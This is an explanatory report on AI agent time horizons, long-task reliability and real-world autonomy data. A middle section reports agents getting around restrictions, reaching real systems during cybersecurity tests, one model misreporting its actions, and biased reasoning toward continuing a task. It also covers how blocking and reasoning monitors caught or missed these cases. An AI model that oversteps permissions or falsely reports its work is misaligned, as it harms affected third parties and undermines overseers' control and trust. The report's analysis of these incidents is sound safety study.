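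METR estimates the horizon in three stages. It pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses experts' estimates. It then runs the agent on the tasks, checking for reward hacks with software and by hand. Finally it fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. If *h* is the horizon and *t* the human time for a task, the curve can have the form

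*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ),

where *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. Take a horizon of 40 hours and, for simplicity, *b* = 1. The agent would then succeed on 80% of ten-hour tasks and 33% of 80-hour tasks. An employer who can't accept failure half the time should look at the 80% horizon, which METR also reports. In this invented case it is a quarter of the headline figure.

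The horizon measures how hard a task is, though the name leads many people to think that an agent with a 40-hour horizon works alone for 40 hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A thousand separate one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among several workers. METR uses long tasks to mean work such as debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that only someone who remembers the previous attempts can understand. The budget program is a very small example of this kind of work.

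METR times people who are new to each task, so a 40-hour horizon corresponds to less than a week's work by someone who already knows the project.

### The latest figures and how far to trust them

METR's older tasks became too easy during 2026. In January, METR (2026) reported that even its expanded collection had relatively few tasks long enough to challenge the newest models, and by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was imprecise as a result. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

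METR's November 20 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information as reporting that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months.

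A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. From 2019 through 2025 the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, so it grew less than fourfold annually. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, with only a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. A working week is about 40 hours, so progress has reached the top of that range. The comparison isn't exact because METR has changed the tasks.

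The growth rate of AI agents' time horizons is better established than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons themselves by 28% to 47%. If the human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, a horizon would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

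ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. That would make those tasks look shorter than they are, which might affect the doubling time.

A task that takes humans twice as long may also not be twice as hard for an AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This may explain some of the rapid growth in time horizons in the early years. Outside that range, the relationship was close to what METR assumes, so the objection applies less to progress on longer tasks.

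### Long work without an automatic check

METR designed most of its original tasks so that a computer could score the result. An agent can often test its own progress on such a task, which makes it much easier to know when to replan. METR's earlier research found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole.

The November update has similar results for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, describes two of the new tasks. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who often criticizes AI evaluations, welcomed the more open-ended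 tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

Tests of ordinary office work support the same conclusion. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, tried six models, including the two that lead its index of general capabilities, on tasks from its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That standard is demanding, and a report that falls short of it may still save a researcher a day, but the researcher loses part of that time if they have to find the faults in a long report before using it.

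Some trials also last for days of elapsed time, such as TasteVal, which has a 120-hour limit. The best model outperformed the human experts when it knew how its work would be scored, while an earlier model seemed to do much worse when it had to guess. These results and METR's suggest that current agents replan well when they get reliable feedback on whether the last step worked, and much less well when they have to judge that for themselves.

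An agent that is programming can tell from a failing test that its plan needs to change. If it designs an evaluation that measures the wrong thing, the evaluation still runs without errors, so nothing prompts the agent to start again. This may explain how an agent can finish a week of programming and still produce a useless evaluation.

### When a plan meets a restriction

Suppose the first bank's settings in the budget program are in a file that belongs to another team. The agent's new plan requires changing that file, but the harness blocks the change. The agent could ask for permission, stop and report that it can't finish, or look for a permitted solution, such as giving only the second bank a separate setting. It could also find a way to change the file anyway.

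A refusal has much the same effect on a planning loop as a failed test, because both rule out a step. A model that has learned to try another route after a failed test may do the same after a refusal. Several disclosures in 2026 describe agents doing this or going beyond the task in other ways.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes the mildest of these cases. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. The cases included reaching data behind an access control or a fee, and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. US government agencies ran some of the websites. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered the behavior much less severe than the incidents it had disclosed before.

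Those earlier incidents occurred in cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in July that models had reached real systems during safety testing. Anthropic's models were supposed to attack fictional targets without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately allowed internet access.

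| Disclosure | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents | tests before release, built by an outside partner | four incidents, in seven runs, of unauthorized access to real systems |
| UK AI Security Institute | a government test of Claude Mythos 5, with cyber safeguards off | actions outside the test's scope in nine of 43 runs |
| Anthropic's October cases | evaluations and internal use | restrictions worked around, with minimal impact |
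| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's internal tests | actions beyond the assigned task, and false reports about them |

None of the cases in the table came from a customer using a finished product. OpenAI has also published individual cases of misbehaving agents, and Fortune counted 19 of them by October 16, 2026, most from May or June. This count can't show how common the behavior is, because it leaves out the runs in which nothing went wrong.

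The British test gives a rate of 21%, although with 43 runs the true figure could plausibly be between about 11% and 35%. That rate is not a sound estimate for an agent that pays internet bills, because the model in the test had to break into a simulated network, and Anthropic had switched off protections that its general-release models have.

### A model that misreported its work

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, but canceled the launch in late September. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that the model did not follow instructions closely enough, used outside tools and services beyond the scope of its assignment without asking, and was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed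 apps*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of staying within authorized limits and one of reporting its actions.

False reports are especially harmful in long tasks because later decisions depend on them. If the agent writes that the budget program's tests pass when they don't, the developer may start using the program, a lead agent may assign the next piece of work, and a later session may read the claim in its notes and build on it. In the earlier calculation, a false report lowers *c* because it hides errors from anyone who might have fixed them.

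A model can give a false report without lying. After a long session, the harness may have replaced the record of a failed test with a summary that leaves it out, and the model may then report what the summary implies. That would be a reason to improve the summaries, but OpenAI described the problem as deception and dropped the model. It later released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the six models in Epoch's office-work trial.

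### Over-persistence and its rivals

The simplest explanation for agents that go around restrictions is over-persistence: they keep trying to complete a task after they should have stopped. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of its cybersecurity incidents, in which the runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic identified recklessness, a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task, as one of two recurring faults. The models kept to their assigned exercises, and Anthropic found no sign of other goals. In some cases they did try to stop. An internal research model ended its attack once it realized that its environment was real, but when Anthropic restarted it from points in the same incident, it usually continued.

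The models may have made an honest mistake. Their instructions described a simulation, and in their written reasoning they often called the real internet simulated. Anthropic favored this explanation in July. It later tested the explanation by restarting the models partway through the incidents with altered evidence, because an honestly mistaken model should stop once the evidence is clearer.

Claude Opus 4.7 partly behaved as this explanation predicts. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. By contrast, clearer signs that it was on the real internet made Claude Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but didn't meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

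Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same results from the incident, without the work that led up to them. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. The model could evidently interpret the evidence correctly, but interpreted it differently when the correct conclusion would have meant giving up the task. Anthropic calls this second fault biased reasoning. This bias makes over-persistence more serious, because an agent that interprets evidence in favor of continuing can't be relied on to notice that it has reached a limit.

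A more alarming possibility is that the models had aims of their own. Anthropic found no evidence of this, nor of coordination between agents or attempts to evade oversight, but it was investigating its own models and relied heavily on their written reasoning, which can be incomplete. Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. This suggests that it adjusted its answers to its audience, but it doesn't show that the model had any aim beyond finishing the exercise. Anthropic has agreed to let METR investigate independently.

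Training may have produced the persistence. A model rewarded for finishing tasks could learn to treat every barrier as a problem to solve. Anthropic found some biased reasoning in its training records, but the rate didn't rise during training, as it should have if training were directly rewarding it. The company could not identify a single cause. Adding more training in good behavior reduced the problem.

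Part of what happened must be due to the tests themselves, because a cybersecurity exercise rewards a model for getting past defenses and so encourages persistence. For this reason, Anthropic considers such severe behavior unlikely in ordinary use. But its October cases also came from internal use, and Claude went around restrictions there too. The effects were much milder, so the setting may affect how much harm over-persistence does more than whether it occurs.

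Over-persistence is therefore the best explanation for most of the published cases, with biased reasoning making it worse in at least one model. Over-persistence explains GPT-6.1 Astra's unauthorized actions fairly well but not its false reports, since lying about a step doesn't help complete it. A model might learn to misreport if its training rewarded work that looked finished, but the published accounts of GPT-6.1 Astra don't establish that this happened.

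Newer models seem to have improved but are still not reliable. Anthropic built a simulated version of the most serious incident. In that simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so it is hard to know what they would have done on a real system.

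### Should an agent fail on purpose?

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal described in September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It would require models to accept being shut down and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft was not yet using the draft in training and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027, so the draft is evidence of what the company wants rather than how its agents behave.

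Under this rule, the agent working on the budget program should report that the second bank still doesn't work if it isn't allowed to change the other team's settings file and has no other permitted solution. The developer loses an afternoon, but the agent doesn't change another team's file without that team's knowledge.

The rule is harder to apply when the agent can't tell a restriction from an ordinary obstacle. A file may be read-only because somebody decided the agent shouldn't change it, or because a developer copied it carelessly. An agent that always assumed the second would eventually ignore somebody's decision, but one that stopped at every read-only file would be useless for long tasks, because most of its usefulness comes from replanning around obstacles.

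Overriding a deliberate lock is usually worse than asking about an accidental one. Asking wastes a few minutes, while overriding can affect people who never agreed to use the agent. The agent should therefore ask unless it is almost certain the lock is accidental, according to Horvitz's calculation for unprompted help. Overnight, when nobody can answer, it can continue with steps that don't depend on the file.

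A rule of this kind still depends on a model that may misread the evidence, so companies also put controls in the harness. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, used in its internal tests, that checks for attempts to escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person, so the agent fails the task even if the model would have continued.

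Anthropic tested its monitors on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The new blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior, and the safety check in Claude Code's automatic mode would have stopped two of the three incidents. Another kind of monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterward, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation led the monitor to the same conclusion.

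## How much autonomy agents are given in use, compared with forecasts

Few people leave an agent working alone for ten hours or more, as happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents. In early 2026, half of Claude Code's stretches of work lasted less than about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

Product documents and usage records together suggest that people give agents considerably less freedom than the products allow.

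### What 30 products allow

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documents of 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025. It grades agents on the five-level autonomy scale that Feng helped devise, which runs from level 1, where the user directs everything, to level 5, where the user only observes.

The researchers used language models to find 95 candidates and applied three sets of criteria. An agent had to accept a high-level task, make at least three tool calls by itself, change things on a computer and adapt to related tasks. It also had to be prominent, for example by attracting 10,000 searches or having a developer worth at least $1 billion. Finally, it had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming. This excluded GitHub Copilot, which only helps with code, but not Claude Code, which can do many other jobs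 by writing programs.

Seven of the researchers then recorded 45 facts about each agent, or 1,350 in all. Each person covered certain kinds of fact for all 30 agents, so the same expert judged every product's approval rules, for example. A second person reviewed every entry. The two disagreed on 37 entries and settled those by discussion. The researchers read manuals, websites and papers, and opened accounts where they could, but they did not test how the agents behaved.

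| Kind of agent | Number | Usual autonomy level | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat programs with tools | 12 | 1–3 | gives an instruction, reads the result, gives the next one |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 | sends a request and has little chance to steer until the agent finishes |
| Business agents, during design | 13 | 1–2 | chooses triggers, actions and limits, often on a visual canvas |
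| The same business agents, once deployed | 13 | 3–5 | may be absent when a new email or a changed record starts the agent |

The ranges are approximate. For example, ChatGPT Agent belongs to the chat group, but Staufer and colleagues place it at levels 2 to 4 because it can act on websites and stops for approval at steps such as checkout. The levels describe the user's role, not how much work the agent does, so a browser agent that books a restaurant table in three minutes without asking anything ranks above a programming agent that works for an hour and asks two questions.

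For products that let customers build their own agents, the researchers graded the most capable version a customer could readily set up. HubSpot's Breeze reaches level 5 when a change in a customer database triggers it automatically. However, HubSpot requires a person to approve the agent's actions unless the customer turns this requirement off. The grade therefore shows how much autonomy a business can give the agent, and many may give it less.

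The selection also pushes the grades up, because only agents at level 2 or above could enter the index. The results therefore can't show how autonomous the average product is. The index doesn't cover dots, Muse or Claude Duet because the researchers stopped collecting data at the end of 2025.

The researchers found no public information for 227 of the index's 1,350 entries. Of these gaps, 135 (59%) were in safety, evaluation and social impact, which account for only 240 entries (18%). Business agents were missing 66% of their safety information, browser agents 60% and chat agents 44%. The researchers could fill in all eight safety entries for Claude Code, but only one each for Manus and Moonshot AI's agent.

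According to the AI Agent Index website, 13 agents have frontier levels of autonomy. Only four (ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use) had published safety evaluations of the agent itself. Testing the underlying model is a poor substitute, because a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation may still do damage when it has a browser and someone's password. Four agents that could run on their own had no documented way for a user to stop them.

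A company with a blank entry may have tested its agent privately, or published the results in a language other than English or Mandarin. The researchers gave every company four weeks to correct its entries, but only four of the 30 offered substantive comments. The index therefore shows a gap in disclosure, and a customer choosing between two agents can't tell whether it reflects a gap in testing.

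### How long Claude Code works before it stops

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage records instead. In Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions, and it timed each turn from when the agent started working until it stopped. It had less information about agents that other companies build on its models, because it receives their tool calls as separate requests and can't reliably join them into sessions. For these agents, it took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls and had Claude use the context of each call to estimate how risky the call was and whether a person was involved.

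Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. Only one turn in 1,000 lasts longer than this. At about four turns per session, a typical user would have one such turn in 250 sessions.

The median turn stayed between 40 and 55 seconds. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, quoted that result and added, "Enough said." That comment is a little unfair, because the median includes quick tasks such as renaming a file. Claude Code was also gaining new users fast, and new users tend to supervise it closely. This may partly explain why the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, when the number of users doubled in about a month.

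Experienced users tend to give Claude Code more autonomy. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. Claude Code asks before each action by default, so users had to change a setting to allow this. Growing trust probably explains some of the increase, but some new users may not have found the setting. People who dislike delegating may also stop using it before their 750th session, which would raise the average among those who remain.

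Experienced users also interrupt more, stopping the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it for around ten sessions. Anthropic suggests that beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. If so, users may still be watching the agent in some of the 40% of sessions with automatic approval.

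The agent also stops on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Its most common reason, in 35% of cases, was to offer a choice between approaches. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, in 32% of cases. Some of the agent's questions may have been unnecessary, but it evidently initiates a fair amount of the supervision in Claude Code.

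In the sample of outside tool calls, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. Human involvement fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, perhaps because people don't want to approve several hundred steps. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that it had sometimes identified a person where there was none, so the true figures for human involvement are probably lower.

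Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer, but that is about 8,000 actions in the sample, some of which may have been simulations. Businesses mostly seem to grant autonomy where mistakes would do little harm. One of the most autonomous groups of calls was heartbeat checks, in which an agent starts up to see whether a computer system is working properly. It scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk.

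### Do people hold capable agents back?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It contrasts Claude Code's longest turns, then about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours. Anthropic cautions that the two figures are not directly comparable, and they measure such different things that the contrast does not hold.

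METR's time horizon measures how long a task would take a skilled person, while Anthropic timed the agent itself, which usually works faster. An agent seven times faster than a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, almost exactly as long as the longest turns lasted. On that assumption, the most ambitious users were already giving agents as much autonomy as the agents could handle. But a long turn can also mean that the agent got stuck, for example by spending 45 minutes on a ten-minute job.

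Failure also has different consequences in the two measurements. In METR's tests, an agent can fail half the time without harming anyone, and it has no user to ask for help. Someone whose agent is changing a company's billing program would be foolish to leave it unsupervised at those odds, so a difference between the tests and normal use doesn't show that users are too cautious.

Two other observations support the overhang better. First, the longest turns grew steadily, without a jump at each new model release, as they might if something other than ability had been limiting them. But people adopt a new model at different times and take a while to discover what it can do, so jumps in ability could still produce steady growth.

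From August to December 2025, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The models also improved over those months, so staff may have intervened less because less was going wrong. In that case, the autonomy they gave the agent rose with its ability instead of lagging behind it.

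Like METR, OpenAI has published figures based on human working time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, found that over the previous six months, more than half of its researchers' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one intervention. OpenAI published a second report on November 18, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives its estimates of how often agents finished a research task without human help.

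| Estimated human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The success rate also depended on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring a model's training but 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for users.

These rates rose very quickly but are far below what METR's tests would suggest. An agent that finishes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has something like a three-hour horizon, while the latest models reach about a working week on METR's tasks. Part of the gap comes from how each organization measures. METR times people who are new to a task, and OpenAI's researchers may have stepped in when the agent would have managed without them. But those researchers build the models and have good reason to trust them, so excessive caution is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Real research tasks are probably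 harder for agents than test tasks of the same length.

Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes a researcher named Hall who asked an agent to update an old paper. With little prompting, it collected new data, ran the analyses and drafted a new version. Hall then hired a graduate student to check everything by hand. Without that check, the paper would have looked like a success for full autonomy, but the agent had missed some data and coded some incorrectly. Hall concluded that it needed close supervision by someone with a doctoral student's expertise.

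The overhang is probably real for routine steps that are easy to undo. A user gains little from approving every edit to a file under version control, since any edit can be reversed. For long tasks whose errors are hard to see, the evidence from OpenAI and Hall suggests that people intervene because agents need it.

### Who plans and who does the work

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined who makes the decisions, which time and approvals don't show. It covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by roughly 235,000 people from October 2025 to April 2026. A model identified the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or the agent. Planning decisions covered what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions included which files to change and which commands to run.

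On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. In the household budget program, the user would decide to support a second bank and to require that the totals match its statements. The agent would decide where to put the new code and how to read the dates, and might also make some planning decisions, such as giving each bank its own settings.

The agent took about 16 actions between messages when it made over 80% of the planning decisions, and about eight when the user made over 80% of the execution decisions. One message from an expert led to about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Expertise here means knowledge of the task, so an accountant who can't program may be an expert at reconciling accounts.

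Novices' sessions met Anthropic's strictest standard of success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level and above. This suggests that people who can give an agent more work per instruction also get more out of it. The measurement may exaggerate the difference, because models judged both expertise and success from the same transcript, and a smooth session can make its user look more expert. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, which helps address other explanations for the difference but not this one.

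The study covers only interactive sessions, in which a person exchanges messages with the agent. It leaves out automated runs, such as the ones Dan Holloran's computer starts five times a day. Anthropic acknowledges that automated runs are a substantial share of activity. The 70% figure therefore describes people working alongside an agent and may be quite wrong for an always-on agent.

Later figures from inside AI companies show a similar division of labor. According to Decrypt, Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Both can be true because an agent can write every line of a change that a person specified and corrected. The remaining 12% is a considerable amount of work for a company of that size, although a person may still have reviewed those changes before they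 took effect.

At OpenAI, the amount of work agents do has grown much faster than their role in choosing it. By mid-August 2026, agents in the research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labor. Until June, they had worked less than the people did. Yet high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output, and OpenAI writes that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

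### A few heavy users and everyone else

In June 2026, OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than five million weekly Codex users, over six times as many as in February. About 20% were knowledge workers outside software, and their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers.

Five million people are a small part of OpenAI's audience. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) compared Codex with ordinary ChatGPT among people with personal accounts, people with accounts through an organization, and OpenAI's own staff. The first two rows of the table cover users of either product over 28 days, and the last two cover Codex users over one week in June.

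| | Personal accounts | Organizations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex | under 1% | 17.3% | nearly all |
| Share of output tokens from Codex | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Never ran two agents at once | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Used at least one skill (a reusable set of instructions) | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

Fewer than one in five users in organizations had tried Codex, but it produced nearly two thirds of the text, because agents write a great deal and a few people use them heavily. For example, if nine engineers each generate 1,000 tokens in ChatGPT and a tenth generates 70,000 with an agent, the agent accounts for 89% of the group's output even though only one engineer in ten uses it. The actual figures for engineers show a similar gap, with Codex producing 88.3% of their combined output but only 26.8% of the average engineer's. Agents can therefore do most of a company's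 AI work even when only a handful of employees use them heavily.

Running time is just as uneven. On June 11, the median OpenAI employee who used Codex had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours, equivalent to three agents running for the full 24 hours. Outside OpenAI, the median user ran agents only occasionally.

People are also asking agents to do longer tasks. The share of individual Codex users who made at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. A model estimated these times from the text of the requests, in a sample of 0.1% of personal accounts. The figures don't show whether Codex completed the tasks. The largest requests usually came first in a conversation and smaller corrections followed, so an eight-hour request didn't necessarily mean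 eight hours of work without help.

Johnston and colleagues present agent use by OpenAI's staff as a preview of what use may look like once the obstacles to adoption are gone. Most of the researchers work for OpenAI, which also paid the two outside academics among the leading contributors as contractors, so the company has an interest in that picture. Its staff have unlimited use, training and colleagues who built the product. Still, adoption was fast even in departments with no technical reason to lead it. In functions such as legal and recruiting, Codex's share of AI output was close to zero in January 2026, reached about 20% by early April and then rose to about 75% within a month, during a company-wide effort to promote it. Other employers could probably achieve some of that effect with a similar effort.

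Surveys of businesses give much higher numbers. In a McKinsey survey from the summer of 2025, which Staufer and colleagues cite, 62% of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with AI agents. That category includes firms where only one manager briefly tried an agent. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, and Staufer and colleagues warn that such reports are prone to hype.

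Kharazian (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, concludes from the records of Ramp, a company that issues corporate cards, that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. If agents ran around the clock, a business would use about as many tokens on Sunday as on any other day, or 14.3% of the week's total. Sunday's actual share was 9.8% in the last quarter of 2025 and 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as the share of card purchases made on Sundays.

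That is good evidence that most business use is not yet autonomous, but weaker evidence that autonomous use is rare or shrinking. If 6% of the tokens from the rest of a company's use fell on Sunday, agents working evenly through the week would account for about 4% of the company's total. If only 4% fell on Sunday, agents would account for 22%. Use by agents could also have grown while its share fell. If total use had tripled over the period, Sunday use would have nearly doubled.

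One of Kharazian's readers raised a different problem, which is that customers send most of their questions on weekdays, so an agent that answered them all without human help would still have little to do on Sunday. The weekly pattern can therefore reveal a software factory that never stops, but not whether an agent that is idle on weekends is supervised or is autonomous and waiting for office work. The data also come from businesses, so they exclude personal agents that check a household's inbox on Sunday morning.

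### Forecasts and what happened

AI companies have promised effective agents for years. Despite the rapid growth of Codex, Axios still wrote in June 2026, in *AI agents are here for real this time*, that agents acting as people's "minions" at work and at home "might soon be a reality". That forecast gives no date, which makes it harder to check.

Forecasts from five sources in 2025 cover much of the range of opinion. Sam Altman of OpenAI made one in a January blog post, *Reflections*. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that follows a fictional leading AI company. Gartner, a consultancy, issued several numerical forecasts over the summer. Isa Fulford, who worked on ChatGPT Agent at OpenAI, discussed the product's future in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *OpenAI Just Released ChatGPT Agent, Its Most Powerful Agent Yet*. Andrej Karpathy,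 an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, gave a more skeptical view in an October interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel.

| Forecaster | Prediction | By when | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | the first agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | 2025 | partly right for programming; broad growth came in 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | personal agents work but struggle to gain wide use | mid-2025 | right |
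| *AI 2027* | AI makes the leading company's algorithmic progress 50% faster | early 2026 | unclear; companies report different effects |
| Fulford | agents do things for users without being asked | no date | true in a limited form |
| Karpathy | agents need about a decade to become like capable employees | about 2035 | too early to judge |
| Gartner | 40% of business applications include task-specific agents | 2026 | unresolved |
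| Gartner | companies cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects | end of 2027 | not yet due |
| Gartner | agents make at least 15% of daily work decisions autonomously | 2028 | not yet due |

Agents had joined the workforce by the end of 2025, as Altman forecast, in the sense that programmers were giving them real work every day. His claim about companies' output is harder to support. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, so most of the adoption came after the deadline. The available measurements are also mostly of tokens, hours and requests, all of which a company can increase without producing anything more that its customers want. Altman said only that these things "may" happen, which makes his forecast difficult to refute but also less informative.

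*AI 2027* was accurate about what agents would generally be like. It described assistants in 2025 that could order food or update a spreadsheet but made too many mistakes for most people to use them, and programming agents that had already begun to change their users' jobs. For early 2026, it compared the best agent to a scatterbrained employee who does well under careful management. OpenAI's finding that over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed an intervention closely fits this description.

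The scenario's 50% figure is harder to check. Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October 2026. OpenAI says its tools are "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but warns that the overall pace probably won't match individual measures, such as the number of experiments. Faster programming speeds up research only until something else, such as a shortage of chips, becomes the bottleneck. The forecast could therefore have been right about how much agents would help with code but wrong about how much this would speed up research.

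Fulford said that "right now every agent task is initiated by the user" and that agents should in future act without being asked. ChatGPT Pulse did so within months, and dots have done so since September 2026, although they can only read their users' apps, not change anything in them, when working unasked. A person still usually decides whether an agent goes ahead with a task it has found itself.

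When people called 2025 "the year of agents", Karpathy proposed the decade of agents instead. He thought agents were not yet good enough to work like an employee or an intern, partly because they could not learn continually or use a computer well. A year later, agents keep notes between sessions and operate browsers, but the notes are still a limited substitute for learning on the job. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days.

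That is faster progress than Karpathy's forecast of a decade might suggest, at least in programming and research. But Karpathy meant an agent that a manager could employ in place of a person, and OpenAI's definition leaves out much of what makes an intern useful, such as noticing that the task is a mistake. None of the six models in Epoch AI's office-work trial met its standard for employees. Karpathy's forecast has about nine years left, and it would look too slow if agents met standards like that one in the next few years.

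Gartner's forecast for 2026 is about what vendors will sell. It counts applications that include an agent, so it could come true even if most customers leave the agent switched off. The forecast about canceled projects is compatible with rapid growth, because a company might cancel four of ten pilot projects and expand the other six.

Whether agents make 15% of daily work decisions, as predicted, depends almost entirely on what counts as a decision. In Claude Code sessions, the agent makes about 80% of the decisions about how to carry out the work, and Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. If choosing which file to edit counts, many programmers passed 15% two years before the forecast date. Even the research staff at OpenAI may be well below 15% if a decision counts only when no person set the aim or checked the result.
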